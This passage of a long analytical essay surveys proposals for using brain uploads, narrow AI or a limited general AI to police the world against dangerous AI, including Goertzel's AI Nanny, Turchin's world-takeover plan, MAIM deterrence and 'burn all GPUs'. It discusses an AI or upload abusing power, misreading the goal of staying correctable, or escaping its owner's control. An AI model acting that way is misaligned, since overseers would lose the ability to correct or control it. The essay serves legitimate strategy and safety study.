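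Yudkowsky also considered a closer race, in which every state has uploads that run at 10,000 times human speed. One state discovers how to make its uploads think 50 per cent faster, 50 minutes before anyone else does. In those 50 minutes, its uploads would do about 521 days of thinking, while the other states' uploads would do about 347. The faster uploads could use the extra half-year to look for further improvements. The states could keep the race even by sharing every discovery, but only if none of them secretly held back a better one.

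The value of a head start, measured in thinking time, is its length multiplied by the speed of the uploads.

| Speed compared with a person | 50-minute lead | One-day lead | One-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-hundredth | 30 seconds | 14 minutes | 3.7 days |
| 5 times | 4 hours | 5 days | 5 years |
| 1,000 times | 35 days | 2.7 years | 1,000 years |
| 10,000 times | 347 days | 27 years | 10,000 years |
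| 1 million times | 95 years | 2,700 years | 1 million years |

If the first good uploads ran at a hundredth of human speed, they would experience a day's lead as about 14 minutes. Yudkowsky therefore thought that uploads developed gradually, before computers could run them quickly, would give nobody a special advantage unless a team found a way to make its slow uploads much more intelligent very quickly.

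With conventional chips, the result would be closer to the slow case. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, estimates that a single upload running at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. Renting them would cost about $40,000 an hour. These figures are rough, and many were produced with the help of an AI model.

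The memo puts an upload's top speed at about five times human speed. The computer has to update every neuron once per tenth of a millisecond of the upload's time, and all the chips have to finish one step before any can start the next. At 10,000 times human speed, each step would last ten nanoseconds. Light travels only three metres in that time, so signals could not cross a large computer hall before the next step began. Yudkowsky's scenario therefore needs the tiny, fast computers he expected molecular factories to make.

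Even very fast uploads would have to wait for physical processes. An uploaded biologist running at 10,000 times human speed would experience a one-day experiment as a 27-year wait. A lead in thinking time would help most in work that needs few experiments, such as mathematics and software.

Yudkowsky called this whole future "a wrong turn" and wanted people to avoid it. He also did not believe it would happen, because he expected an uncontrolled AI to come first.

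### Police or researchers

A group with a large lead in uploads could use them to police everyone else, or to find a better solution before anyone caught up.

Turchin's working draft *First human upload as AI Nanny* proposes using an uploaded human mind as a global police force. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had earlier suggested an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman AI that would watch the world and stop people from building anything more dangerous. Turchin thinks a superhuman nanny would be as hard to control as any other superintelligence, so he would use an upload instead. The developers would choose someone trained in moral philosophy, programming and AI safety who was happy to exist as many copies. After years of preparation, they would end that person's life and scan the brain. The upload, or a council of several different uploads, would then run on most of the world's computers as a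 surveillance system that stopped dangerous projects in advance.

Turchin believes an upload would be safer than other AI because it would have human values and understand its instructions in context. Its overseers could follow its thoughts, which he expects to take the form of inner speech. It would also struggle to improve itself, because it would consist of about 10^15 bytes of tangled code and its working memory would be no larger than a person's.

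He also lists many ways an upload could fail. It might abuse its power, resent its enslavement, become depressed, or lose its mental stability after a small change to its software. He suggests that the developers could test it extensively and use narrow AI to record its thoughts, regulate its emotions and watch for mental illness. But nobody can test how a person would behave with power over the whole world, and Turchin warns that a candidate who looks ideal might be a psychopath. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* expresses doubt that even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would stay trustworthy in such strange circumstances. It adds that developers can see more of what happens inside a language model than inside an upload, and will have put far more work into testing the model.

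Turchin's argument that the upload would be safe also implies limits on what it could do. He estimates that running it 1,000 times faster would improve its performance only by about the logarithm of 1,000, which is three or seven depending on the base. The nanny would therefore need many uploads. At 20,000 chips each, assigning one to every person on Earth would require 160 trillion chips, about four million times the 2026 memo's forecast of the world's stock at the end of the year. A realistic force would be much smaller, with ordinary software searching records and passing only suspicious cases to an upload.

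Uploads would help most with detection, because they could understand what they saw as well as record it. They could not by themselves force anyone to comply. A state with nuclear weapons could refuse to install the surveillance system, and the uploads' owner would need some other weapon to compel it. Keeping the uploads exclusive would also be difficult, because a thief could obtain the whole police force by copying one file, although a file of several petabytes would take time to smuggle out.

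Salamon is more interested in uploads as researchers. If the leading project was four years ahead and its uploads ran at 1,000 times human speed, they would have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures for more powerful AI. Faster computers would speed up both the uploads and the AI programs they were studying, so the programs would not seem any faster to them. The fifty uploaded researchers in Arbital's example of a pivotal act would work in much the same way.

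A defender of pivotal acts has described a similar plan in an online discussion. A limited general AI would help people create fast uploads, which would then design a fully aligned superintelligence. With a long enough lead, nobody would have to interfere physically with anyone else. He has since given up on the plan because he doubts that people can align even the limited AI well enough.

The research plan demands less than the police plan. It requires neither worldwide surveillance nor power over other countries, and it has to last only until the researchers finish. But it works only if the uploads finish before any rival completes a dangerous AI, because the uploads would have no means of stopping one. The plan also usually ends in a superintelligence, so people would have more time to solve the control problem but would still have to solve it.

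### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

Nobody is close to uploading a person. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Complete maps of neural connections exist only for very small animals.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest detailed map | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | whole nervous system, about ten times over | basic movement |
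| Fruit fly | 166,700 | whole brain and nerve cord | some circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | one cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the brain | cortical activity, with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | 86 billion | one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | tests of scale with simplified neurons |

In the human sample, researchers had fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

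The newest map is of a male fly's brain. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* reported in September 2026 that it contains 124 million synaptic connections. Researchers cut the tissue, which was about the size of a poppy seed, into 66 pieces and imaged them with seven electron microscopes running for a year. FlyWire's map of a female fly's brain, published in October 2024, covered 139,255 neurons.

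In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems used a replica of those 139,255 neurons to drive a virtual body. The simulated fly walked, turned and groomed its antennae, but according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), it could not form memories.

After the September map came out, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026) responded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". A wiring diagram gives the number of connections between neurons, but not their exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of the cells. Modellers have to guess or fit these values, and one well-known model gave every neuron the same ones. In many of the videos, a separately trained program produced most of the virtual fly's behaviour, and the wiring had little effect.

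*The digital sphinx* (Tuthill 2026) shows how misleading such demonstrations can be. Tuthill and his colleagues connected the wiring of a worm, which has no legs, to a virtual fly's body and trained a neural network to translate between the two. The virtual fly walked like a real one, but the researchers learned nothing about either animal from it. Lifelike behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a model works like the brain it copies. This would be a serious problem for anyone recruiting uploaded police, because recruiters would have to judge the uploads' loyalty largely by their behaviour.

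Some larger projects are not uploads. Dueweke (2025) describes a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Nobody has mapped that much of any mouse's brain, so the model cannot be a copy of an individual animal. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) aims to build a predictive model of the human brain from scans of people watching, listening and describing their experiences. Such scans cannot pick out single neurons. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that collecting the data will take five years and that questions remain about whether the model will be feasible or useful.

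Brain mapping is getting much cheaper. The original worm map cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, and recent work on young zebrafish cost about $100. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 by 2030. Mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion at $100 per neuron, or $86 billion at $1.

Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, and that correcting the tracing of its neurons by hand would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. AI has since brought the cost of correction down to roughly that of imaging. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calculates that about 16,000 microscopes could image a human brain in a year, for perhaps $4 billion with the cheapest suitable technology. The images would take up two to three billion terabytes before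 compression.

A bigger gap is in knowledge of how a brain changes as it learns, because nobody knows the rules. Imaging every synapse under a microscope destroys the tissue, so researchers cannot follow the same synapses over days. Most models therefore keep the connections frozen, and according to the memo, a frozen upload would probably behave plausibly for seconds or minutes at most. Even Shulman's short-lived workers would need to last longer than that. Slightly wrong rules could also change the person, since drugs that make small changes to brain chemistry can alter memory and mood. An early upload might be, in the memo's words, "effectively drunk or insane". The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that emulating a human brain is a few decades away.

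### Whether dangerous AI would come first

Uploads can end the acute risk period only if they arrive before anyone can build a dangerous AI. The opposite order looks much more likely, because anyone who could run an upload would probably already have what they needed to run a dangerous AI.

They would certainly have computers powerful enough to run AI systems of human ability. The memo estimates that an upload running at human speed would need between 3 × 10^17 and 10^18 operations a second, even after engineers made it more efficient. It compares this with the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that about 10^15 might be enough to match the brain's cognitive work by other means. If both figures are right, a machine that could run one upload could run between 300 and 1,000 such AI systems.

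They might also have the knowledge. Salamon notes that uploads depend on computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and that progress in any of these also speeds up AI that imitates the brain. A commenter on a later essay about uploads argued that scanning would advance over decades from insects to monkeys to people, and that AI developers could train their systems on the partial results throughout. The essay suggested funding better scanners but not better models of neurons, on the grounds that the models would help AI more. But Salamon considered computational neuroscience the most likely bottleneck, so that policy would probably leave out the work that most needs funding.

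Turchin replies that the uploaded nanny would prevent anyone from building a superintelligence. This works only if the nanny is built before a superintelligence is, and he admits that brain scanning lags "catastrophically" behind other AI. As a substitute, he suggests an AI with the same functional parts as a human brain, trained until it behaves like a person. He concedes that a simple and effective version of this would be the kind of AI he wants to avoid.

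A general AI could speed up the work, as in Arbital's example, but it could not skip the physical steps. According to the memo, the AI would need at least six months, and more realistically over a year. Researchers would have to grow neurons, study how they change, and test the whole process on mice before scanning a person. The AI's owner would have to hold back every rival project in the meantime. An owner who could do that would already have a way to police the world, and would need uploads mainly as researchers.

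Uploads make most sense during a long international halt to AI development, which is when MIRI now wants to use them. The memo gives a probability of about 1 per cent that the world agrees to a halt and uploads turn out to be useful. Uploads would also make the halt harder to maintain. Salamon argues that if human researchers can design a general AI, uploaded ones can do it faster, so a world with uploads will end up with either such an AI or a permanent stop to the research. Whoever enforced the halt would have to control every computer able to run an upload, as well as every AI laboratory.

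## Proposals to enforce order with narrow AI

Nobody can upload a person yet, but AI software already does some of the work a world police force would do, such as searching records, recognising faces and breaking into computers. The first plan to use AI to hold back superintelligence required a general AI smarter than people. A later version relies on narrow AI, which is strong in some fields but lacks general problem-solving ability.

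### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a machine that would protect people from their own technology "not forever, but just for a while". He published an academic version the following year. His argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can realistically halt the progress of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and small groups can do more damage with less money and intelligence.
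3. People will become less and less able to monitor this progress and prevent disasters.
4. An AI Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could be relied on to bring about a good future.
5. A permanent or very long ban on new technology would be undesirable.

The Nanny would have access to surveillance systems all over the world. It would also control a huge number of robots, along with automated factories, buildings and cars. Its designers would give it a fixed set of goals:

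- It should not change its goals or quickly make itself more intelligent.
- It should hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
- It should help to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods.
- It should stop anyone from developing technology that threatens its other goals.
- It should avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance.
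- It should listen to thoughtful people who believe it has misunderstood its goals.

Goertzel wanted the Nanny to be only mildly superhuman, by which he meant perhaps as far above people as people are above apes. He relied on this gap when critics asked how the Nanny would recognise a rival technology smarter than itself, comparing its task to supervising the projects of a room full of chimpanzees. A machine that far above people would meet most definitions of superintelligence, so his plan starts by building much of what it is meant to postpone.

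Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked at the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI), objected in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) that making a Nanny safe would require solving most of the original problem. Their objection challenges the fourth premise, and the list of goals supports it. The Nanny would have to avoid what most people would oppose, which means predicting how billions of people would judge plans they had never heard of. It would also have to respect their judgement rather than change their minds, which would be easier. Teaching a machine to do this reliably is a large part of the alignment problem.

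Goertzel replies that a Nanny would not keep redesigning itself, so its makers could skip the very hard task of keeping its goals stable through many rounds of self-improvement. That would remove a real difficulty, but a machine that controls the world's factories could do enormous harm with a badly specified goal even if it never became smarter. Goertzel admits that nobody could specify the goals perfectly. He relies on the Nanny being open to correction, but concedes that it might misinterpret the goal of staying open to correction too. He answers only "Oops" to the objection that someone might notice a fatal flaw just after switching the Nanny on.

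If people still did not know how to build a safe successor when the 200-year limit arrived, Goertzel would favour running the Nanny for another couple of centuries. But its instructions would require it to hand over control by the deadline and to resist any change to its goals, so the designers would have to write in the extension before starting the Nanny.

Goertzel accepted that installing the Nanny would require something like a world government. Either the most powerful countries would cooperate, or one party would install it without asking the others. He preferred an open, international and democratic project, partly because outsiders who suspected the developers of keeping a secret override might torture them for the password.

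### Turchin's narrow AI nanny

In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin looks for a nanny that is not superintelligent. He describes the problem as a contradiction in which general AI must not exist, because nobody can prove that it is safe, but must also exist, because only powerful AI could police the world against dangers such as engineered diseases. He considers three ways round this. Developers could attach the AI to a human mind as an enhancement, start from a human brain (as in his plan for an uploaded nanny), or leave out general intelligence and make up for it with data and other resources. The paper explores the third option.

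He thinks an intelligence agency of a nuclear superpower is the likeliest place for this to happen. Such an agency has money, computers, secret data and experienced researchers, and the state behind it already has nuclear weapons. It can also read everything that other AI researchers publish while publishing nothing itself. Writing in about 2018, Turchin thought that only the United States and China had the resources and determination. His plan has four steps:

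1. The agency gains a decisive advantage and confirms that it has one.
2. Its country uses the advantage to take over the world.
3. The new rulers set up an "AI Police" to watch for dangerous AI research and other global risks.
4. They ban advanced AI research, or let it continue slowly along some safe path.

Turchin says this is the logical course for a hypothetical rational agent but "not what we recommend". He would much prefer that countries form a United Nations committee for preventing global risks, and he thought a small risk of catastrophe, such as a dangerous pandemic, might persuade them. The Covid-19 pandemic began about two years later, but it did not lead to a committee with such powers.

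Turchin mainly has in mind an advantage in information. AI that can sift intercepted messages, break codes and find patterns in enormous databases might let the agency learn its rivals' secrets while keeping its own. He also mentions better military planning, cheaper weapons and cyberweapons, and thinks a real advantage would combine several of these. The country might not have to fight. In what he describes as an "almost peaceful world takeover", it could convince its rivals that they would lose a war, perhaps after a demonstration, and make them accept inspections.

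An information advantage would remain useful after the takeover, because software that uncovers a rival government's secrets could also look for hidden laboratories. An owner whose software was only good at planning wars would have to create a police system quickly after winning.

The AI Police would identify every laboratory and researcher capable of dangerous work, and install monitoring tools in those laboratories to look for early signs of a forbidden project. Turchin bases the idea on a programme in New Orleans that used Palantir software to identify potential criminals from their social network activity, so that the police could watch them more closely. However, police forces can learn to identify likely criminals from records of many thousands of past crimes, while the AI Police would have records of few or no attempts to build an illegal superintelligence.

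### From information to obedience

Turchin's second step is the weakest. He notes that most of the advantages he describes are major strategic advantages in Sotala's sense, not decisive ones, and warns that a smaller advantage makes the attempt riskier and probably more violent.

Nuclear weapons are an especially hard case, because a country might know where all its rival's weapons were and still be unable to stop every one of them. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* collects arguments on both sides of a related question, including the argument that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable a large nuclear arsenal completely. Commanders can keep their control systems off computer networks, and dozens of warheads might survive an attack. If a superintelligence might fail at this, a collection of narrow systems seems much less likely to succeed.

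An information advantage is also hard to use as a threat, because making the threat reveals the advantage. Once a government learned that a rival was reading its messages, it could change its codes, disconnect its computers and move its weapons. During the Second World War, the Allies worked hard to conceal that they had broken the German Enigma cipher. Turchin's agency would have to reveal at least some of its capabilities when it made its demands, and then win before its targets adapted.

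### Knowing who is ahead

A country could have a decisive advantage and never use it because it did not know it was ahead. Turchin points out that governments can be deliberately vague about what they can do. In 1947, two years before its first test, the Soviet Union announced that the secret of the atomic bomb was no longer a secret, which left other countries unsure how far it had got. If neither side can tell who is ahead, both may hold back. Turchin therefore thinks the agency would need very intrusive surveillance of its rivals before it could safely try anything else.

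He believes narrow AI is unusually good at providing this knowledge, and Enigma is his main example. He reasons that if the Germans had been as good at breaking codes as the Allies, they would have realised how weak their own codes were and replaced them, so their continued use of Enigma showed the Allies that Germany was behind. This inference is doubtful, because German naval intelligence was itself reading a cipher that the Allies used for Atlantic convoys until June 1943, and both sides went on trusting codes that the other had broken.

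Turchin estimates that a decisive advantage from narrow AI may last no more than a year, but he gives no calculation. Within that year, the agency would have to make sure of its lead, force every capable country to submit and get monitoring tools into their laboratories. A ban that worked would then keep rivals from catching up. If the agency ran out of time, it would face rivals that had nearly caught up and now knew what it intended.

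Turchin lists several ways the plan could end in disaster. A country that overestimated its lead could start a world war. If it won, it might set up a totalitarian or thoroughly corrupt world government, and people resisting that government might turn to catastrophic terrorism. A government that refused to develop more advanced AI might fail to foresee new dangers, while one that did develop it would face the control problem again. He also expects that anyone who tried to take over the world would probably have nationalist or sectarian aims, with AI safety as an afterthought. Even so, he thinks such rulers would restrict other AI projects, because they would have learned from their victory how powerful AI was.

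### How long recent leads have lasted

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic restricted access to a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. The programme was defensive and did not aim to rule anyone or stop other companies' research. Mythos is also a general-purpose model, not narrow AI in Turchin's sense. The episode still gives some evidence on exclusivity, since for a time one company decided who could use an exceptionally strong tool for breaking into computers.

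Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but was unsure how much practical difference Mythos made to finding them. The jump was about seven months ahead of the trend, meaning that AI improving at its usual rate would have reached the same level about seven months later. That figure does not measure how close any particular competitor was.

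On 9 June 2026, about two months after restricting Mythos, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, so ordinary users may not have had Fable 5's full hacking ability. Anthropic chose to give up this part of its exclusivity, which a government trying to keep a monopoly would not have done.

Such a government would still have had to worry about models developed elsewhere. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. If that lag applied to Mythos, anyone could have had a comparable model by October or November, and nobody could have recalled it once people had copied it.

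Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, estimate that China was about six months behind the United States in AI from 2022 to 2025. They add that a finished model is a set of files, which China could very likely steal if it wanted to. A thief would still need enough computers to run many copies.

All these leads are shorter than Turchin's year. In 1946 the United Nations commission took more than six months just to vote on the Baruch Plan, so leads this short would leave little time to negotiate inspections and install monitors worldwide. Public evidence cannot rule out a longer secret lead, and Turchin's agency would work in secret. Someone who had worked in cryptography told him in an online discussion that the US National Security Agency was generally thought to be 20 to 30 years ahead of published research in that field. But this person knew of no reason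 to think the agency had a similar lead in AI, because it had mostly recruited pure mathematicians.

Project Glasswing also shows that using a hacking tool for defence conflicts with using it for coercion, because attackers can no longer use a flaw once defenders repair it. A company that shares its best hacking tool with defenders makes everyone safer, but loses whatever power over others the tool might have given it. To keep that power, it would have to leave other people's software vulnerable.

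A short lead would matter more if AI started improving much faster. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a country only months ahead could leave its rivals far behind if it fully automated AI research. Narrow AI would be poorly suited to this, because a system that can do all AI research, from choosing the questions to designing its own successor, is close to a general AI. A country that lengthened its lead this way would run the risk that Turchin's plan was meant to avoid.

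### Sabotage by rivals

Turchin's plan also depends on other countries letting the leader get far enough ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect those countries to attack the leader's AI projects before that happens. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers do not attack each other because each could destroy the other in return.

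The standoff would work like this:

1. One country sees that a rival may soon build a superintelligence, and expects to be at the rival's mercy afterwards.
2. It cannot trust promises of restraint, so it threatens to disable the project. It would begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and attack data centres physically only as a last resort.
3. The leader takes the threat seriously, because its data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground.
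4. The leader slows down or negotiates, since it would rather give up some progress than risk a war.

The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Countries would discuss such limits in advance and leave their projects open to inspection and sabotage. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* compares this to the Cold War, when a destabilising pursuit of nuclear monopoly gave way to stability between two armed powers. On this view, the world is safer if nobody can get an exclusive technology.

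MAIM is about superintelligence, but the motive for sabotage applies to any lead that could let one country dominate others. Turchin's agency might be harder to stop, because a secret codebreaking programme could run in ordinary government buildings and need not involve automated AI research. Once the agency made its demands, it would lose that secrecy, and every nuclear power would have a reason to attack it.

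### Criticism of the deterrence plan

Wildeford and Delaney argue that sabotaging AI projects lacks most of the features that made nuclear deterrence stable.

| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Why AI sabotage differs |
|---|---|
| A missile launch is an unmistakable line. | AI improves in small steps, and no single step clearly calls for an attack. |
| The target can see an attack coming. | Developers could hide or spread out their work, and outsiders could misjudge how capable a system is. |
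| The target knows who attacked. | AI can imitate other countries' methods and make attacks hard to trace. |
| The target can still strike back afterwards. | Nobody knows whether this would hold for attacks by advanced AI. |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds. | Developers could rebuild a data centre or move the work elsewhere. |
| The weapons do not launch themselves. | An advanced AI might escape its owner's control. |
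| Both sides understand the situation. | Governments have not yet adopted these rules. |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong comparison, because nuclear deterrence is a threat to retaliate for an attack, whereas MAIM is a threat to stop a project before it becomes dangerous, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. The saboteur therefore doesn't need to be able to survive a first strike, or even to be identifiable. This answers two rows of the table, but the saboteur still has to notice the project in time and succeed in stopping it. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the effort against Iran as ongoing, so sabotage may work only as long as somebody keeps it up.

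They also argue that a line can deter people without being precise. American generals have suggested that a severe enough cyberattack on essential infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The exact threshold is unknown, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. This example is weaker than it looks, because a country usually has little to gain from blacking out a nuclear power in peacetime but might think it had far more to gain from building a superintelligence.

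Another criticism is that the leading country has little incentive to stop its AI programme. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the American research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a country loses about as much by stopping as by having its programme sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage.

Whether this is right depends on the value of winning (V), the probability that sabotage succeeds (s), and the leader's losses from successful sabotage beyond its programme (C), such as damage and the risk of war. Carrying on is worth (1 − s)V − sC more than stopping, so the threat deters the leader only if C is greater than V(1 − s)/s. If C is zero, a leader with any chance of escaping sabotage should carry on, as Rehman and colleagues suggest. If sabotage works nine times in ten, C has to exceed only a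 ninth of V. If it works half the time, C has to exceed V. A leader that expects to rule the world will put V very high, so unreliable sabotage would have to come with a threat of something terrible to deter it.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a country that refused to be deterred. The country would have to protect its data centres with money it could otherwise spend on research, and its refusal to negotiate would show others what it intended. But better protection could make the standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, deterrence would depend entirely on threats of missile strikes.

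Such threats may not be believable. Wildeford and Delaney point out that China could provoke a nuclear war by sabotaging an American project, and might prefer to risk American superintelligence. A saboteur might also have too little time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja report that another critic, David Abecassis, thinks an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, but they think months or years more likely, which would leave time to respond.

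Delaney has estimated how likely the whole sequence is, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that, if it does, Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down after such a delay. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent.

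His figures also imply about a 17 per cent chance of a confrontation between two nuclear powers in which neither gives way, though he does not calculate this. China carries out damaging attacks in 42 per cent of cases (0.7 × 0.6), and the United States refuses to back down in two-fifths of those. These figures are one person's rough judgements, but if they are roughly right, the chance of peace after a Chinese attack is only 60 per cent.

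Hendrycks and Khoja reply that much of this danger comes from the race to superintelligence itself. They argue that frightened countries might attack one another even without MAIM, and that agreed limits, inspections and gradual escalation would make mistakes less likely. They do not expect MAIM to last indefinitely, but hope it will prevent a dangerous bid for superintelligence for some years while countries negotiate something more reliable. Turchin had considered a similar balance between two AI powers. He thought it might work as a kind of global nanny, but much less well than a single one, because each side would be tempted to escape the balance by rushing towards superintelligence.

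Other researchers at RAND want to depend less on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes that countries restrain themselves, reassure one another and make themselves harder to harm. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. A country that could survive its rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack first. But this resilience would protect it mainly from other countries. If the greatest danger is an AI that nobody can control, a strategy that does not change the pace of development does not end the acute risk period.

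## Using a limited general AI to shut down rival projects

The narrow AI in Turchin's plan could give a government a lot of information about its rivals, but it probably could not force a nuclear power to obey. A general AI might, because its owner could ask it to invent whatever technology was needed. In MIRI's 2017 account of how things could go well, a leading project builds a general AI with as few capabilities as possible and uses it to end the acute risk period. People most often suggest using it to shut down every other project that could build a dangerous AI.

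### Destroying the world's AI chips

Yudkowsky's usual example is "burn all GPUs". GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips that do most of the computing for advanced AI. In the example, an AI designs molecule-sized machines, and its operators release them into the open air to spread across the Earth, find the GPUs and melt them. Yudkowsky has added in discussion that the machines would have to stop anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. No one could then build general AI until the operators lifted the restriction.

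He does not recommend this. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he writes that all known pivotal acts are too extreme for public debate, so he picked an example he could disown. He calls the example "a mild overestimate" of the power required. The machines would have to work worldwide without hurting people or damaging essential infrastructure, and he thinks anyone who could make them safe could find an easier task. He has said he can see an easier act but has not published it, so nobody else can judge how much easier or more acceptable it is.

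The example of an AI able to destroy every GPU in the world is mainly useful for testing whether a proposal for making AI safe would work on an AI that powerful. Yudkowsky finds that many proposals fail, either because the resulting AI would be too weak to do anything comparable or because the safety method would not control one that could. His standard of success is low because he expects present methods to kill everyone. He would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal task if its chance of killing more than a billion people were below 50 per cent.

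### Whether an AI could be strong enough and still safe

Many people have looked for a "pivotal weak act", a task that an AI could do while it was still too weak to cause a disaster even if its goals were wrong. *AGI Ruin* argues that there are none:

1. GPUs are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do it too.
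2. If the leading developers all hold back, they only postpone this, unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide.
3. A developer who builds a weak, harmless AI does not stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. A sponge is harmless too.
4. It takes a lot of power to stop the others, because they do not want to stop and have roughly the same abilities as the leader.
5. If people could work out how to do it themselves, they could do it now. They therefore need an AI that can do things they could not have worked out.
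6. An AI with that much ability can kill everyone unless its makers have succeeded in designing it not to.

Yudkowsky also doubts that developers could give an AI only the dangerous ability they want, because an AI that learns one task can often do similar ones. For example, a system that has learned to drive red cars can drive blue ones. The AI also couldn't practise the act itself. Developers can let it fail a million times at a cheap, harmless task, but they cannot let it fail a thousand times at burning all GPUs, because people would notice. Its abilities and good behaviour would both have to carry over to conditions very unlike its training.

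The fifth step is open to doubt, because people sometimes know how to do something and refuse. One critic pointed out that a government could fire a nuclear missile at every chip factory on Earth without help from AI. Yudkowsky answered that this would not be pivotal, because people would rebuild the factories within a generation, or better algorithms would let them run a dangerous AI on the old chips. The critic replied that if AI was going to kill everyone in six months to two years, another ten years would give researchers five to twenty times as long to solve alignment. Under Arbital's definition, gaining those years would be pivotal only if somebody was likely to use them to make the world safe.

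A defender of Yudkowsky argued that if a workable pivotal act existed, people would already be carrying it out. A critic objected that by this reasoning nobody could ever invent anything. The defender replied that inventors build on one another's work and have no deadline, whereas a pivotal act has to come before the first dangerous AI. This difference is real, but it shows only that a good plan is hard to find in time.

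The fifth step also depends on a shortage of ideas being the only obstacle, but some tasks are impossible for lack of labour. Inspecting every large data centre in the world every day, for example, requires no new ideas. An AI no cleverer than a competent inspector could do it if its owner ran enough copies. One copy might be fairly safe, but millions with access to every data centre might not be, and the owner would still have to get them into countries that refused.

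The argument is therefore strongest against a small group that acts alone against unwilling rivals, as most proposals for exclusive technology assume. Such a group's "limited" general AI would still have to be able to invent weapons beyond anything people can build. In a published exchange, Yudkowsky wrote that if the feat did not require superintelligence, people could do it right now. On his view, limiting the AI narrows what the superintelligence is used for, but someone still has to build one.

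### Whether anyone has to be stopped

Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that the first safe general AI could not protect the world from a dangerous one built later. A commenter on the 2023 essay *AI regulation may be more important than AI alignment* rejects this. If developers could trust an AI to do research and run industry and security forces, it could expand into unclaimed parts of space, and no later AI could match its resources. It could find software flaws before attackers did, use barriers and sterilisation to block engineered diseases, and meet each nuclear missile with a huge number of interceptors. On this view, a ban on other projects is necessary only if alignment has failed, so that nobody dares let the first AI grow.

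The author replied that an alien industrial power in space would frighten the public, and that an AI aligned with people would have to respect that fear. He also doubted that every AI able to take over the world could build such an industry. The commenter answered that the same rapid growth could let one country safely disarm its rivals. Governments would therefore have to choose between trusting one another to hold back and expanding as fast as they could. The plan may leave one country able to coerce the rest, even if it needs no ban.

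In a more modest version, AI systems do many ordinary jobs, such as running factories, managing armies and enforcing agreements between laboratories. People using well-behaved AI would then be strong enough to defeat a smaller group using dangerous AI. This works if the stronger side wins, but fails if some forms of attack are much easier than defence and only a reckless attacker would use them.

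If AI improves gradually, a series of modest measures can each add a little time or safety, but a very sudden improvement may leave time for only one drastic measure. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has often debated Yudkowsky, defines a slow transition as one in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. According to a comment quoted in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026), he has lowered his estimate of the chance of a slow transition to 40 per cent.

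### After the chips are gone

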